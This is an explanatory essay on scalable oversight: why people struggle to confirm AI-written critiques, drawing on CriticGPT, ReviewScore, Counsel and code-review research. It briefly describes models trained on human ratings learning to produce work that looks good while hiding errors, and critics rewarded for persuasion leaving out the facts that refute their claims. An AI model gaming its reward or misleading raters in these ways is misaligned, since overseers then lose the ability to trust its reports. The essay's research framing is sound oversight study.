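# Why judging a critique of unfamiliar work is hard, and what that means for overseers

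## What it means to judge a critique, and why AI oversight depends on it

A critique states what is wrong with a piece of work. Journals ask peer reviewers for critiques, software teams ask colleagues for them before a change goes into a product, and AI developers now train language models to write them in bulk. Someone then has to judge whether the critique is right and whether the flaw matters. A programmer may rewrite a working function, or a company may retrain an AI model, because that person agreed there was a flaw.

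The author made the work or answers for it, the critic writes a critique of it, and the rater judges the critique. The critic may be a person or an AI model. The work is called the artifact, and it may be a program, a paper, an argument or an AI agent's record of its actions. A critique can contain several claimed flaws, each a statement that one specific thing in the artifact is wrong. Authors who judge a critique of their own work already know what the work was for, but an outside rater, who had no part in making it, has to work that out. The contractors whom AI companies pay to rate critiques are usually outside raters, and the companies rely on their verdicts to supervise AI systems.

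### Making, finding and confirming

Making an artifact, finding a flaw in it and confirming a flaw that someone else claims are separate tasks. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) defines each by its inputs and output. Making takes a question and produces an answer. Finding takes a question and an answer and produces a critique. Confirming takes all three and produces a yes-or-no judgment of whether the critique is valid and helpful. People also fail at these tasks in different ways. Someone who is bad at finding flaws overlooks them, while someone who is bad at confirming them accepts flaws that do not exist or dismisses real ones.

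Many of the studies cited on human judgment of critiques measured how well people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked contractors to list the flaws in short summaries. Contractors who saw eight model-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors might have accepted bad suggestions along with good ones, and had to check for this separately. Yet in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), co-author Jan Leike took the 50% figure as a sign that models can already help people with evaluation, which is a broader claim.

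An experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, comes closer. The researchers hypothesized that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and gave 32 university graduates multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, participants who worked alone got 66% right. Those who first read two other people's solutions got 83%, and those who also read two critiques of them got 91%. Extra effort alone does not explain the gain, since a majority vote among five people working alone reached only 82%. But the researchers scored the answers to the exam questions, and participants never had to decide whether a particular claimed flaw was real. A participant who ignored both critiques and solved the problem from scratch could have scored as well as one who weighed them carefully.

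Evaluations of AI peer reviewers have a similar gap. According to the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), they often measure how fluent a review is, or how much it overlaps with human reviews, without establishing whether the AI correctly identified the important problems. The survey also observes that criticism is becoming easier to produce. Confirming it is not getting easier at the same rate, at least when a person has to do it.

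### Why developers want people to judge AI-written critiques

The demand for such verdicts comes largely from how companies train language models. In training from human feedback, a model writes several answers to the same question and people rate them. Each recorded rating is a label. People are too slow to rate every answer needed for training, so the developer uses the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an answer. The developer then gradually adjusts the first model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

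The reward model learns what raters approve of, including flawed work they approve by mistake. Nobody spots every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that a model trained on such ratings may therefore learn to produce work that looks good but contains the kinds of error people miss. An AI critic is meant to point out these errors so that the rater can give a better-informed rating.

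But the critic needs training too. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained theirs in much the same way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their model wrote several critiques of a piece of code, contractors rated the critiques, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic learned to score well with the reward model. People therefore judge both the answers and the critiques. If raters approve of false claims that sound expert, training will push the critic towards making more of them.

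Developers also need the labels to measure how good a critic is. Precision is the share of the critic's claimed flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose a program has ten flaws and a critic makes eight claims, of which six are true and two are false alarms. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60%. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs.

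How much precision a critic needs depends on what it costs to confirm a claim. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI. They want it to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human verification) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

where P stands for probability. Some invented figures show how the formula behaves. Let a real finding save an hour, let a false alarm do ten minutes' worth of damage, and let the critic be right half the time. If a person can check the claim in five minutes, the average comment is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. If the check takes forty minutes, the same comment from the same critic is worth 30 − 40 − 5, a loss of 15 minutes.

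Precision is also harder than recall to measure without people. A developer with a list of known bugs can count how many of them a critic reports, but a reported problem not on the list may be a false alarm or a real bug that the list missed. Trębacz and colleagues ran into this when they gave their reviewer more computing time. They could measure how many known issues it found, but people would have had to check any new findings.

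### The case that confirming is easy

The hope in using critiques to oversee AI is that people can confirm flaws they couldn't have found in work beyond their own ability, and there is a serious argument that they can.

Checking work often takes much less effort than producing it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Leike's essay adds that spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Computer science formalizes this idea with the class NP, which contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

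A critique saves the rater from having to search for flaws. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) describes a language model that has written an entire code base. People are not good at finding all the bugs in it, but if someone points out a faulty line and the input that triggers the bug, a programmer can check that line.

A critique is also easier to judge because it only has to establish one flaw. Showing that a program is safe means ruling out every harmful input, whereas showing that it is unsafe takes only one, which the critic can supply. Saunders and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, using V(Q, A, C) for the statement that a person recognises C as a valid critique of answer A to question Q. An answer is sound if V is false for every possible C. Finding such an answer and searching through every possible critique of it may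 both be far beyond human ability. AI models can take over both searches, so the person only has to decide whether V is true for the one critique presented.

One of the test problems in the same paper is a simple example of this effect. The task is to choose true or false for a set of letters so that every clause in a long formula holds. One answer sets *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true. The critique states that the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*" fails. A rater only has to look up three letters to see that all three parts of the clause are false, however long the rest of the formula is. But Saunders and colleagues chose these artificial problems partly because critiques of them are easier to evaluate than the answers, and a small program did the judging. The example therefore illustrates the argument but is not evidence that people can do the same with real work.

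The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the idea that checking work is generally easier than producing it. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The post argues that people believe checking is easy because they mostly think about problems selected for being easy to check. A commenter accepts that establishing the security of arbitrary software is very hard, but argues that the objection doesn't apply to critiques, because in practice it is "quite easy to verify a correct claim that code has a security problem". The commenter asks for a counterexample in which a real vulnerability stays hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. The response is that such cases would be hard to notice even if they were common, and that juries often seem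 unable to tell which lawyer has exposed a real hole in the other's case.

The reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but it depends largely on the claim being correct, which a rater does not know in advance. Only a true claim can come with a demonstration. If a false claim is vague ("attackers could exploit this"), the rater is left to try one attack after another without ever being sure that none works. The rater then has to rule out every case, which the critique was supposed to make unnecessary. Wei's essay cites Brandolini's law, a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it. A rater can reject any claim that lacks a demonstration, but will then also reject real flaws that the critic explained badly.

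### What the argument takes for granted

Even for true claims, the argument depends on three conditions.

The flaw has to be in one place. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that complex bugs in real software can spread across many lines and be hard to explain simply, and that they did not study such bugs. Research designs raise the same difficulty. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI models compared two versions of a research proposal that differed only by one deliberate flaw, and even the best models missed many of the flaws. The paper treats these scores as optimistic because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses, and there is no clean version to compare it with.

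The rater must also be able to judge that place without reading everything around it. Trębacz and colleagues compared an AI reviewer that saw only the changed lines of a program with one that could open the whole code base and run it. The reviewer with full access caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Both reviewers were AIs, but a human rater who sees only the changed lines lacks the same information. Permission to run the code matters too. Leike's essay leaves open how much easier checking remains when the code might be malicious and the rater must not run it.

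Finally, the rater has to know which standard the flaw breaks. A wrong sum is wrong by any standard, but much criticism depends on what the author was trying to do. According to Trębacz and colleagues, many of the "issues" a code reviewer might raise are false alarms or come from misreading the author's intentions.

### One program, two comments

In an example from the paper by McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a function that receives a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function converts the path to a full path and raises an error unless the result starts with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT, the critic model that the researchers had trained, commented that this test is insecure because users could get round it with similarly named directories or with symlinks, which are files that redirect to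 another location.

A rater can check the claim about a similarly named directory by inventing one, say "/safedir_evil", and imagining a request for the file "/safedir_evil/passwords.txt". The test compares only the first eight characters of this path, which are "/safedir", so the path passes and the program would open the file, although it lies in a different directory. This part of the claim is true, and a rater with a little programming knowledge can establish it in about a minute. All three conditions hold, since the fault is in one line, the rater can understand that line without the rest of the program, and the task itself states the rule that the line breaks. The symlink part would need its own test. How serious the fault is also remains open, since it does harm only on a machine where such a neighbouring directory exists and holds something private.

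CriticGPT also objected that the same program opens files for reading only, which ignores potential uses that need to write to the file. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated the severity of its other complaints about this code. This comment, too, points to a single line, and anyone who knows the language can see that the line does what the critic describes. The task asks for a function that returns a file and does not mention whether anyone will want to change it. If the function serves documents to visitors of a website, read-only access is a sensible protection. If it belongs to a text editor, users will be unable to save their work. An outside rater who has only the program and the comment cannot tell whether read-only access is a flaw, however many inputs they try, because the answer depends on what the program is for.

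## Splitting a critique into claims that can be checked

A rater who cannot tell whether read-only access is a flaw can still answer part of the question. Splitting the critique into claims separates those the rater can judge from those that someone else must judge.

The first step is to divide the critique into single claimed flaws. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), which studies how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems, uses a workable rule that one claim is one problem the author would answer with one fix or one reply. A cause and its consequence count as one claim. A question counts only if it implies that something is wrong or missing. By this rule, CriticGPT's comment about directory access contains two claims, because adding a slash to the end of "/safedir" in the test would shut out "/safedir_evil" but would not stop a symlink inside the permitted directory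 from leading out of it. A rater who gives one verdict on the whole comment has to accept or reject both claims together.

### Observation, standard and harm

Each claim then divides into three parts. The observation is what the critic states about the artifact. The standard is the requirement that the artifact allegedly fails to meet, and the harm is what will allegedly go wrong as a result. The read-only comment divides like this:

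| Part | In the read-only comment | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The function opens files for reading only | Anyone who can read or run the code |
| Standard | Callers should be able to write to the files | The author, or whoever ordered the program |
| Harm | People will be unable to save their work | The people who use or operate the program |

Government auditors in the United States divide their findings in a similar way. *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the Government Accountability Office's standards, tells auditors to develop the criteria, condition, cause and effect of a finding as far as these are relevant. In Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, the condition is the situation that exists, the criteria are what is "required, desired, or achievable", and the effect is the actual or potential consequence. The cause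 explains why the situation falls short, which helps an auditor recommend a remedy. A rater can usually ignore the cause, because confirming a bug doesn't require knowing why the programmer wrote it. The word "desired" matters more for critiques, because a critic may hold the artifact to an ideal that its author never aimed for.

Checking the observation first makes sense because, if it is false, the rater doesn't need to check the rest of the critique. If it is true but the rater doesn't know whether the standard applies, the rater can record that and ask the author instead of guessing.

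Critics often leave out the standard that makes their evidence count against the work. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, analysed 321,245 weaknesses from human reviews for ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They used a language model to score each weakness from 1 to 5, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A bare assertion gets 1, one with evidence gets 2, and one with a reason linking the evidence to the complaint gets 3. Human reviews averaged 1.58, so raters often have to work out why the reviewer thought the evidence counted against the paper. The average is rough because a language model did the scoring, and it agreed only weakly with a human check on whether a weakness reached level 3 (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

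AI critics can supply more of the argument without choosing more important things to criticize. When Yang and colleagues prompted a model to review like an expert, its average rose from 1.77 to 2.96. The share of the weaknesses it identified that concerned higher-level matters, such as a paper's contribution or assumptions, rose only from 38% to 41%, compared with 45% for human reviewers. A fully argued claim is easier to split, but it may still concern something minor.

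*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is sufficient for a verifier to evaluate the claim. The critique is valid only if the verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. The critic may claim that the answer contains an error, that the question itself is ambiguous or inconsistent, or that the answer omits so much that nobody can check it within the budget. For this last claim, the witness has to identify specific gaps, such as an undefined symbol. Reading the answer more closely will not settle an objection to the question, because the dispute is about the standard for judging the answer.

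### The premises behind a reviewer's complaint

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, split peer reviews more finely, into review points, each a self-contained weakness or question. A weakness is misinformed if it is incorrect or contains incorrect premises about the paper, and a question is misinformed if the paper already answers it. Fifteen graduate students in AI annotated the reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023, with three students judging each point. They judged 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions to be misinformed. The students chose the papers, and several became very well known, such as those that introduced the methods LoRA and ReAct, so the shares could be different for ordinary submissions.

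Ryu and colleagues got the idea of splitting weaknesses into premises from an earlier trial in which three students rated review points from ten papers. When a point was partly true and partly false, the students struggled to decide which part to weigh most. The researchers also note that the human evaluations were sometimes wrong. The students mostly agreed about which questions the paper had already answered and which comments were based on a misunderstanding of it. But when one student dismissed a point as minor, unclear or out of scope, the other two usually disagreed. The researchers therefore scored whether points were misinformed and ignored importance, so a reviewer who correctly reports a trivial fault gets full marks.

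To score a weakness that comes with reasons, a language model first rewrites it as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any premises the reviewer took for granted. It translates the list into formal logic so that a separate program can check whether the conclusion follows, then compares the list with the reviewer's original meaning. If either check fails, the model tries again, for up to ten rounds. Annotators rated the faithfulness of the resulting lists at 4.47 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.91 for lists made without the checks.

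One reviewer complained that a paper on solving problems in smaller steps "lacks insights on key questions", such as whether the model can break down problems very different from the examples it has seen. The first premise in the reconstruction is an observation that the paper does not demonstrate this ability, which a rater can check by reading the paper. The next premise is the reviewer's unstated standard, that a paper without such a demonstration fails to give insight on a key question. Judging that standard takes someone who knows what matters in the field.

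For each premise, annotators chose whether to judge it from the paper, from their own knowledge or from other papers, and this choice can change the verdict. Another reviewer called a method for selecting examples obvious, on the premise that examples should obviously represent the test questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked for this premise in the paper, found an emphasis on diversity instead, and rated it "probably false". Claude Sonnet 4 treated it as general knowledge about machine learning and rated it "probably true", as the human annotators did.

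The annotators agreed only moderately, even after rechecking the points on which they differed. The median Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.49 across the five groups of annotators, with a range of 0.25 to 0.66. Agreement was highest on questions (0.55), lower on weaknesses with reasons (0.46) and lowest on bare assertions (0.39). "The experimental findings in this paper are somewhat trivial" is a bare assertion. It has no premises to separate, and a rater must decide what counts as trivial.

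Splitting brought language models closer to the human verdicts. On weaknesses that came with reasons, GPT-5's kappa with the annotators was 0.18 when both judged each weakness whole, and 0.35 when both judged the premises and the researchers combined the scores. This compares models with people, so it doesn't establish that splitting makes people agree more with one another.

### A critique that sounds decisive and fails

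ReviewScore leaves out how much a flaw matters, which is central to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on philosophy, AI safety, politics and similar subjects. No one can look up the right answer to most of these questions, but the researchers argue that people can still judge whether a particular objection damages a particular argument. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions:

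- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight is the proportion of irrelevant or empty material.

They also score whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and give an overall rating. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. If half the position depends on a claim and the critique half refutes that claim, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

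One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers consider impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. The text presents both premises as purely factual. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique objects that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought" because the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept it without contradiction. The critique still sounds decisive because it is short and clear and attacks the central claim. Three raters gave it 1.00 for centrality and clarity, but between 0 and 0.10 for strength and no more than 0.05 overall.

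Another critique makes the same complaint about the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim that looks factual, and the argument needs it to reach its conclusion. The raters gave this critique 1.00 for strength and at least 0.95 overall.

Claude Opus 4 rated the failed critique 0.9 overall, one of its largest errors on the dataset. A human rater who split the critique carelessly could make the same mistake. The observation that the first premise contains an "ought" is true of its wording, and the standard that a derivation from facts must not start from a premise containing an "ought" is reasonable. But the standard is about what a premise commits its reader to, and this "ought" is only part of a reported belief. Raters therefore have to check whether the standard applies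 to the observation, as well as whether each is true.

### Ratings before and after discussion

Cooper and colleagues tested how far such ratings depend on the rater, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two others rated some, without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the arguments, never merely because others disagreed.

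The researchers compared sets of ratings by a weighted average of the gaps between their scores, with half the weight normally on the overall rating. By this measure, the raters' initial scores were 0.081 to 0.127 from the average of everyone's final scores, and their scores after discussion were 0.058 to 0.069 from it. The initial scores predicted the final average fairly well, and better than GPT-5's scores, which were 0.169 from it. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her first ratings, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judgments while she rechecked, but found that they added little.

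However, the final average is a consensus, and people who talk for hours can converge on a shared mistake. The raters were also a small group of the researchers and their collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the texts differently or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Raters often differed on correctness because they had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, which was easy to fix. After discussion, most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right could still agree closely on its strength.

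Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters scored the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 overall. They disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning so obvious that anyone making the proposal would already have considered it. The proposal did not mention the objection, so the raters had to guess whether its author had considered it.

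### What a single score hides

Under the rubric, a critique can get an overall rating of 0.5 because it raises a significant problem. It can also get 0.5 if it completely refutes the position but contains false statements or is very unclear. Someone who sees only the rating cannot tell whether to look for a refutation in the critique.

In an invented example, two critiques review the "/safedir" program. Critique A correctly reports that the function gives access to neighbouring directories, but also reports a bug that does not exist. Critique B correctly reports a vague variable name and a missing comment. A rater scores A at 0.5 for correctness and 0.6 for the seriousness of what it establishes, and scores B at 1.0 and 0.1. Averaging the two numbers gives both critiques 0.55, and precision alone favours B, 100% to 50%. Yet A would lead the programmer to close a security hole after investigating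 one false alarm as well, while B would only lead to tidier code.

Cooper and colleagues partly avoid this because their overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength. Adding a false claim to a good critique normally lowers its correctness but leaves that product unchanged. Under this method, B would score close to zero. But a developer who keeps only the overall rating cannot tell which claim in A was false. Separate verdicts on each claim preserve that information, as do rubrics in which the reviewer judges a claim's correctness, significance and evidence in turn.

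### What splitting costs

Splitting a critique into claims creates more work for the judge. Gusev used a language model to extract claims and found an average of 7.3 in each ICLR 2027 review. Three reviews of the same paper contained about 19 distinct claims. With three parts to each claim, that makes about 57 judgments per paper. ReviewScore's annotators had about four premises to judge for each weakness that came with reasons. They spent 244 hours on 573 review points, or roughly 25 minutes per point, shared among three people. Judges can save some of this work by stopping when an observation is false, but a critic that is usually right will make few false observations.

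A critique also has no single correct number of claims. Gusev compared the model's lists with 218 reviews that people had already split. The model listed three more claims per review on average, and found more than one claim in 30% of the items that people had treated as single. How finely a critique is split affects any score based on counting its claims. Suppose a critic makes three true claims and one false one, for a precision of 75%. If a finer split turns the false claim into two false claims, precision drops to 60% although the critique has not changed. Developers who compare critics therefore need to split every critique by the same rule.

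Raters may also disagree about one part of a claim because they divided the claim differently. Suppose a critic argues that a voting system is bad because it fails an extremely important test, when the test is unimportant. One rater may think the target is the whole system and call the critique central but weak. Another may think the target is the narrower claim that the system passes the test, and call the critique strong but peripheral. Cooper and colleagues found this so common that they stopped trying to resolve differences in the centrality and strength scores and compared only the product of the two.

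Splitting a critique can also discard information. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns three evaluators' free-form comments on AI responses into a checklist of specific issues tied to evidence. The procedure drops statements such as "The response is perfectly helpful" as subjective, and where evaluators conflict, it keeps only the consistent criticisms. The checklist is easier to verify, but it may omit a real problem that only one evaluator noticed.

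A flaw spread over several places is the hardest to preserve when splitting a critique. The rubric by Cooper and colleagues includes an argument that Z is true if either X or Y is true. X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting either X or Y alone lowers this to 50%, a reduction of one third, while refuting both lowers it to zero. A rater who receives the two objections as separate claims will score each at about one third and may regard neither as serious, although together they refute the argument. Under the rubric, raters therefore judge how central the attacked claims are in combination. A research paper can fail in the same way if every experiment involves a small, defensible choice that favours the author's method. To preserve such a flaw, whoever splits the critique has to list the combined objection as its own claim, and the rater needs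 to see all the places it refers to.

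## Giving the rater enough context

A rater can see every passage a claim refers to and still give the wrong verdict. The deciding fact may be in another part of the artifact, its history or purpose, the conventions of the field, or the way people use the finished work.

### Facts that reverse a verdict

Suppose a function divides a customer's total spending by the number of orders, and a critic claims that the program will crash when a customer has no orders. A rater who sees only the function will agree, since dividing by zero is an error. But the only code that calls the function is in another file, and it skips customers without orders, so the crash cannot happen. A rater who has the rest of the program will reject the claim. The critic could still recommend a safeguard in case someone later calls the function from elsewhere, but that is a milder claim.

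An apparent fault can turn out to be a merit once the rater knows the work's history. Suppose a team is gradually replacing the way an old code base handles errors. A critic may correctly point out that a new file handles errors differently from all the files around it, and programmers usually want consistent code. But here the new file is right and the older files are out of date. An engineering manager described this difficulty to Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Where old and new code exist side by side, "you want to match the new patterns, not the old patterns", and AI tools can't always distinguish the two. Purpose matters too, since the read-only access in the "/safedir" function is a flaw only if someone needs to edit the files.

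Conventions settle questions that the instructions leave open. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DA-Code, a set of data-science tasks for AI agents. One task asks for purchase statistics by the buyer's device and gender. An agent gave the mean purchase of female Android users as 400.75, while the reference answer is 400.7475035663338. The automatic check counts the agent's answer as wrong, and a rater who has only the two numbers might uphold a critique that the mean is inaccurate. But the task doesn't specify the number of decimal places, and analysts commonly round to two, so a rater who knows the field would reject the critique.

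Knowing how people use the work mostly changes how a rater judges harm. Another developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change to mail software that fixed the reported problem but would have broken how everyone views mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after accepting the change. If a critic had objected beforehand that the change also affected the ordinary view, a rater who knew only the bug report might have dismissed this as a minor side effect, but one who knew how people read their mail would have treated it as a reason to block the change.

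Some of this context is much easier to supply than the rest. A company can give a rater the other files immediately, and it can write down what a program is for. But a convention or a plan to replace old code may be unwritten and known only to the team.

### Understanding as the main difficulty of code review

Code review offers the best evidence on how much missing context matters, because programmers do it every day and their review tools store the comments. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 people from 16 Microsoft product teams review real changes and then interviewed them. They also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They didn't ask about understanding in the interviews, but many interviewees named it as their main challenge. One senior developer said the most difficult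 thing was "understanding the reason of the change". Interviewees also complained about lack of time, but the researchers could always trace this to the effort of understanding the code.

In the survey, 91% of the programmers said they took longer to review files they didn't know. Some explained that even a small change to unfamiliar code can force them to read far more than the change itself. And 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. They said these reviewers find subtle defects and suggest better designs, while reviewers who don't know the files comment on naming and style.

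The stored comments fit this account. Although 44% of the programmers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out simple logic errors. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code. Questions and answers about what the code was doing and why were the second most common kind of comment. Programmers also rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Bacchelli and Bird conclude that reviewers find few deep defects because they do not understand the changes well enough. That is plausible, but the sampled changes may also have contained few deep defects.

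Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, measured the effect of familiarity, again at Microsoft. They asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own code, then labelled another 844 comments themselves. They used both sets to build a program that classifies comments as useful or not. The program relies most on whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment. They ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five large projects.

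When people reviewed a file for the first time, only 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project. Among people who had reviewed the file before, the share was 65% to 71%. The share rose with experience up to about five earlier reviews, then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Having edited the file also helped in most projects, but by less. In the Bing project, the share was 71% for people who had edited the file and 60% for those who hadn't, and people who had edited a file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once.

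Being on the author's team made almost no difference to how useful a reviewer's comments were. In the Azure project, 68.0% of teammates' comments were useful, compared with 69.4% of comments from other teams. Reviewers seem to have benefited more from knowing the file than from knowing the author, which is encouraging for anyone who employs outside raters, because an outsider can learn a file.

But the figures do not measure precision. Bosu and colleagues count a newcomer's question about why the code works a certain way as not useful, even though the question makes no false claim. Their program also misclassified about one comment in six. People who keep reviewing the same file may also be better reviewers in general, since teams can choose whom to ask.

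Both studies also concern people who write critiques, not people who judge them. But one explanation Bosu and colleagues offer for the low figures applies to raters too. First-time reviewers may report problems that don't exist because they make incorrect assumptions about the design. A rater who makes the same assumptions will confirm those problems.

AI reviewers have similar trouble. In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues asked developers how often they ran into various problems with AI review. Of the respondents, 32% said that at least half the time they got feedback that was wrong because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. For feedback that was wrong because the AI had ignored relevant code or documentation outside the change, the figure was 28%. These are shares of developers, not of wrong comments, and they rely on the developers' own diagnosis of what went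 wrong.

In the same survey, 28% of respondents found AI feedback difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time. One interviewee described AI comments that make no sense, although "superficially it might make sense", and said that people follow them and introduce new problems into the code. Those people acted as raters and accepted a mistaken criticism as valid.

### Seeing the change or the whole repository

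When an AI reviewer makes mistakes because it ignored other code, the company can let it read that code. Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate AI reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. A GPT-5 reviewer that could run code and open every file in the project did better than one that saw only the changed lines.

Even when GPT-5 saw only the code change, it made many comments about important problems, but it also raised many false alarms. Full access reduced the false alarms, and special training for code review improved the results further. The researchers let the model read more and run the code at the same time, so it is unclear how much each helped. Reviewing only the change is still fastest.

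The comparison measures how much context a critic needs. A rater may need less, because a good critic can point to the few files that prove a true claim. In the example of the customer without orders, a critic could prove a real fault by citing a line that calls the function for such a customer. The rater would then need to read only two short passages, however large the program was.

False claims are harder to judge, because the critic has often overlooked the fact that refutes them. A critic that has not read the calling code won't cite it. If the rater sees only what the critic saw, the rater can make the same mistake and label a false alarm as a real flaw. A critic that has read the calling code could also leave it out if its training rewards it for persuading raters. The rater therefore needs access to at least as much material as the critic, including files that the critique never mentions.

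This affects the comparison itself, because people had to decide which comments were wrong. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how much of each repository these evaluators read. If they read little, they probably accepted some false alarms that they could have caught only by reading the rest of the code. The reviewer restricted to the changed lines was more likely to raise such false alarms, so full access may help more than the researchers measured.

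But raters who can open the repository may still not find what they need. One developer told Newman and colleagues about working in repositories with 22,000 to 25,000 projects, where even an AI may not find how another project solved the same problem. A person could not read all of that to judge one comment.

Being able to run code is probably more useful to a human rater. A rater who runs the complete program for a customer without orders can see whether it crashes without having to find the file that prevents the crash. However, running the program helps only with the observation, not with the standard.

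### Raters who see more than the critic did

When Pisupati and colleagues built Counsel, a public dataset of human verdicts on AI-written critiques, they gave the raters more context than the critics had. The critics reviewed records of AI agents either dealing with simulated customers of an online shop or carrying out the data-science tasks in DA-Code. These critics were AI judges that examined each step an agent took, seeing everything up to that step but nothing after it. When a judge thought a step contained an error, it flagged the step and explained why.

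Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then rated the flags. They could read the agent's complete record, including the steps that came later, as well as what the AI judges had written about other steps. For each flag they chose one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Number of flags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot on | The step contains an error and the explanation is right | 555 | 49% |
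| Poor reasoning | The step contains an error but the explanation is wrong or inadequate | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged | The step does not contain an error | 287 | 25% |

Seeing an agent's later steps helps a rater recognise a premature complaint. In one DA-Code record, a judge flagged an intermediate step as an error. The rater could see how the work continued, considered the step reasonable and chose "should not have flagged". A rater who sees only the beginning of a task often can't tell whether the agent has forgotten something or hasn't got to it yet.

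The three raters agreed well on the 15 records they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. But Pisupati and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the same flags from a partial record. Counsel therefore provides verdicts made with ample context but does not measure how many of them the additional context changed.

Knowing the ending can also mislead a rater. Suppose an agent cancels an order without asking the customer to confirm, and the customer then says cancelling was right. The rater may excuse the step even though the agent got lucky. This matters if the AI judge is supposed to stop agents before they do damage, which is one of the uses Pisupati and colleagues had in mind when they hid the later steps from it. Such a judge should get credit for a warning that was reasonable at the time. A rater could give one verdict after reading up to the flagged step and another after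 reading to the end, which would separate bad warnings from reasonable ones that turned out to be unnecessary.

Counsel also leaves out the errors that the judges failed to flag. The raters saw only records with at least one flag and labelled only the flagged steps. This saved a great deal of work, because checking the other steps means doing the judge's job from the beginning. Because the other steps have no labels, the dataset can measure a judge's precision but not its recall.

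Pisupati and colleagues partly address this by comparing judges on the same records. On DA-Code, the model GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason at length, made 33 spot-on flags and Qwen3 made 19, so they estimate that GPT-OSS-120B had 74% higher recall. If flags on the right step with a poor explanation also count, the totals are 48 and 34, and the lead shrinks to 41%. Neither comparison includes errors that every judge missed.

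### Context that a company withholds

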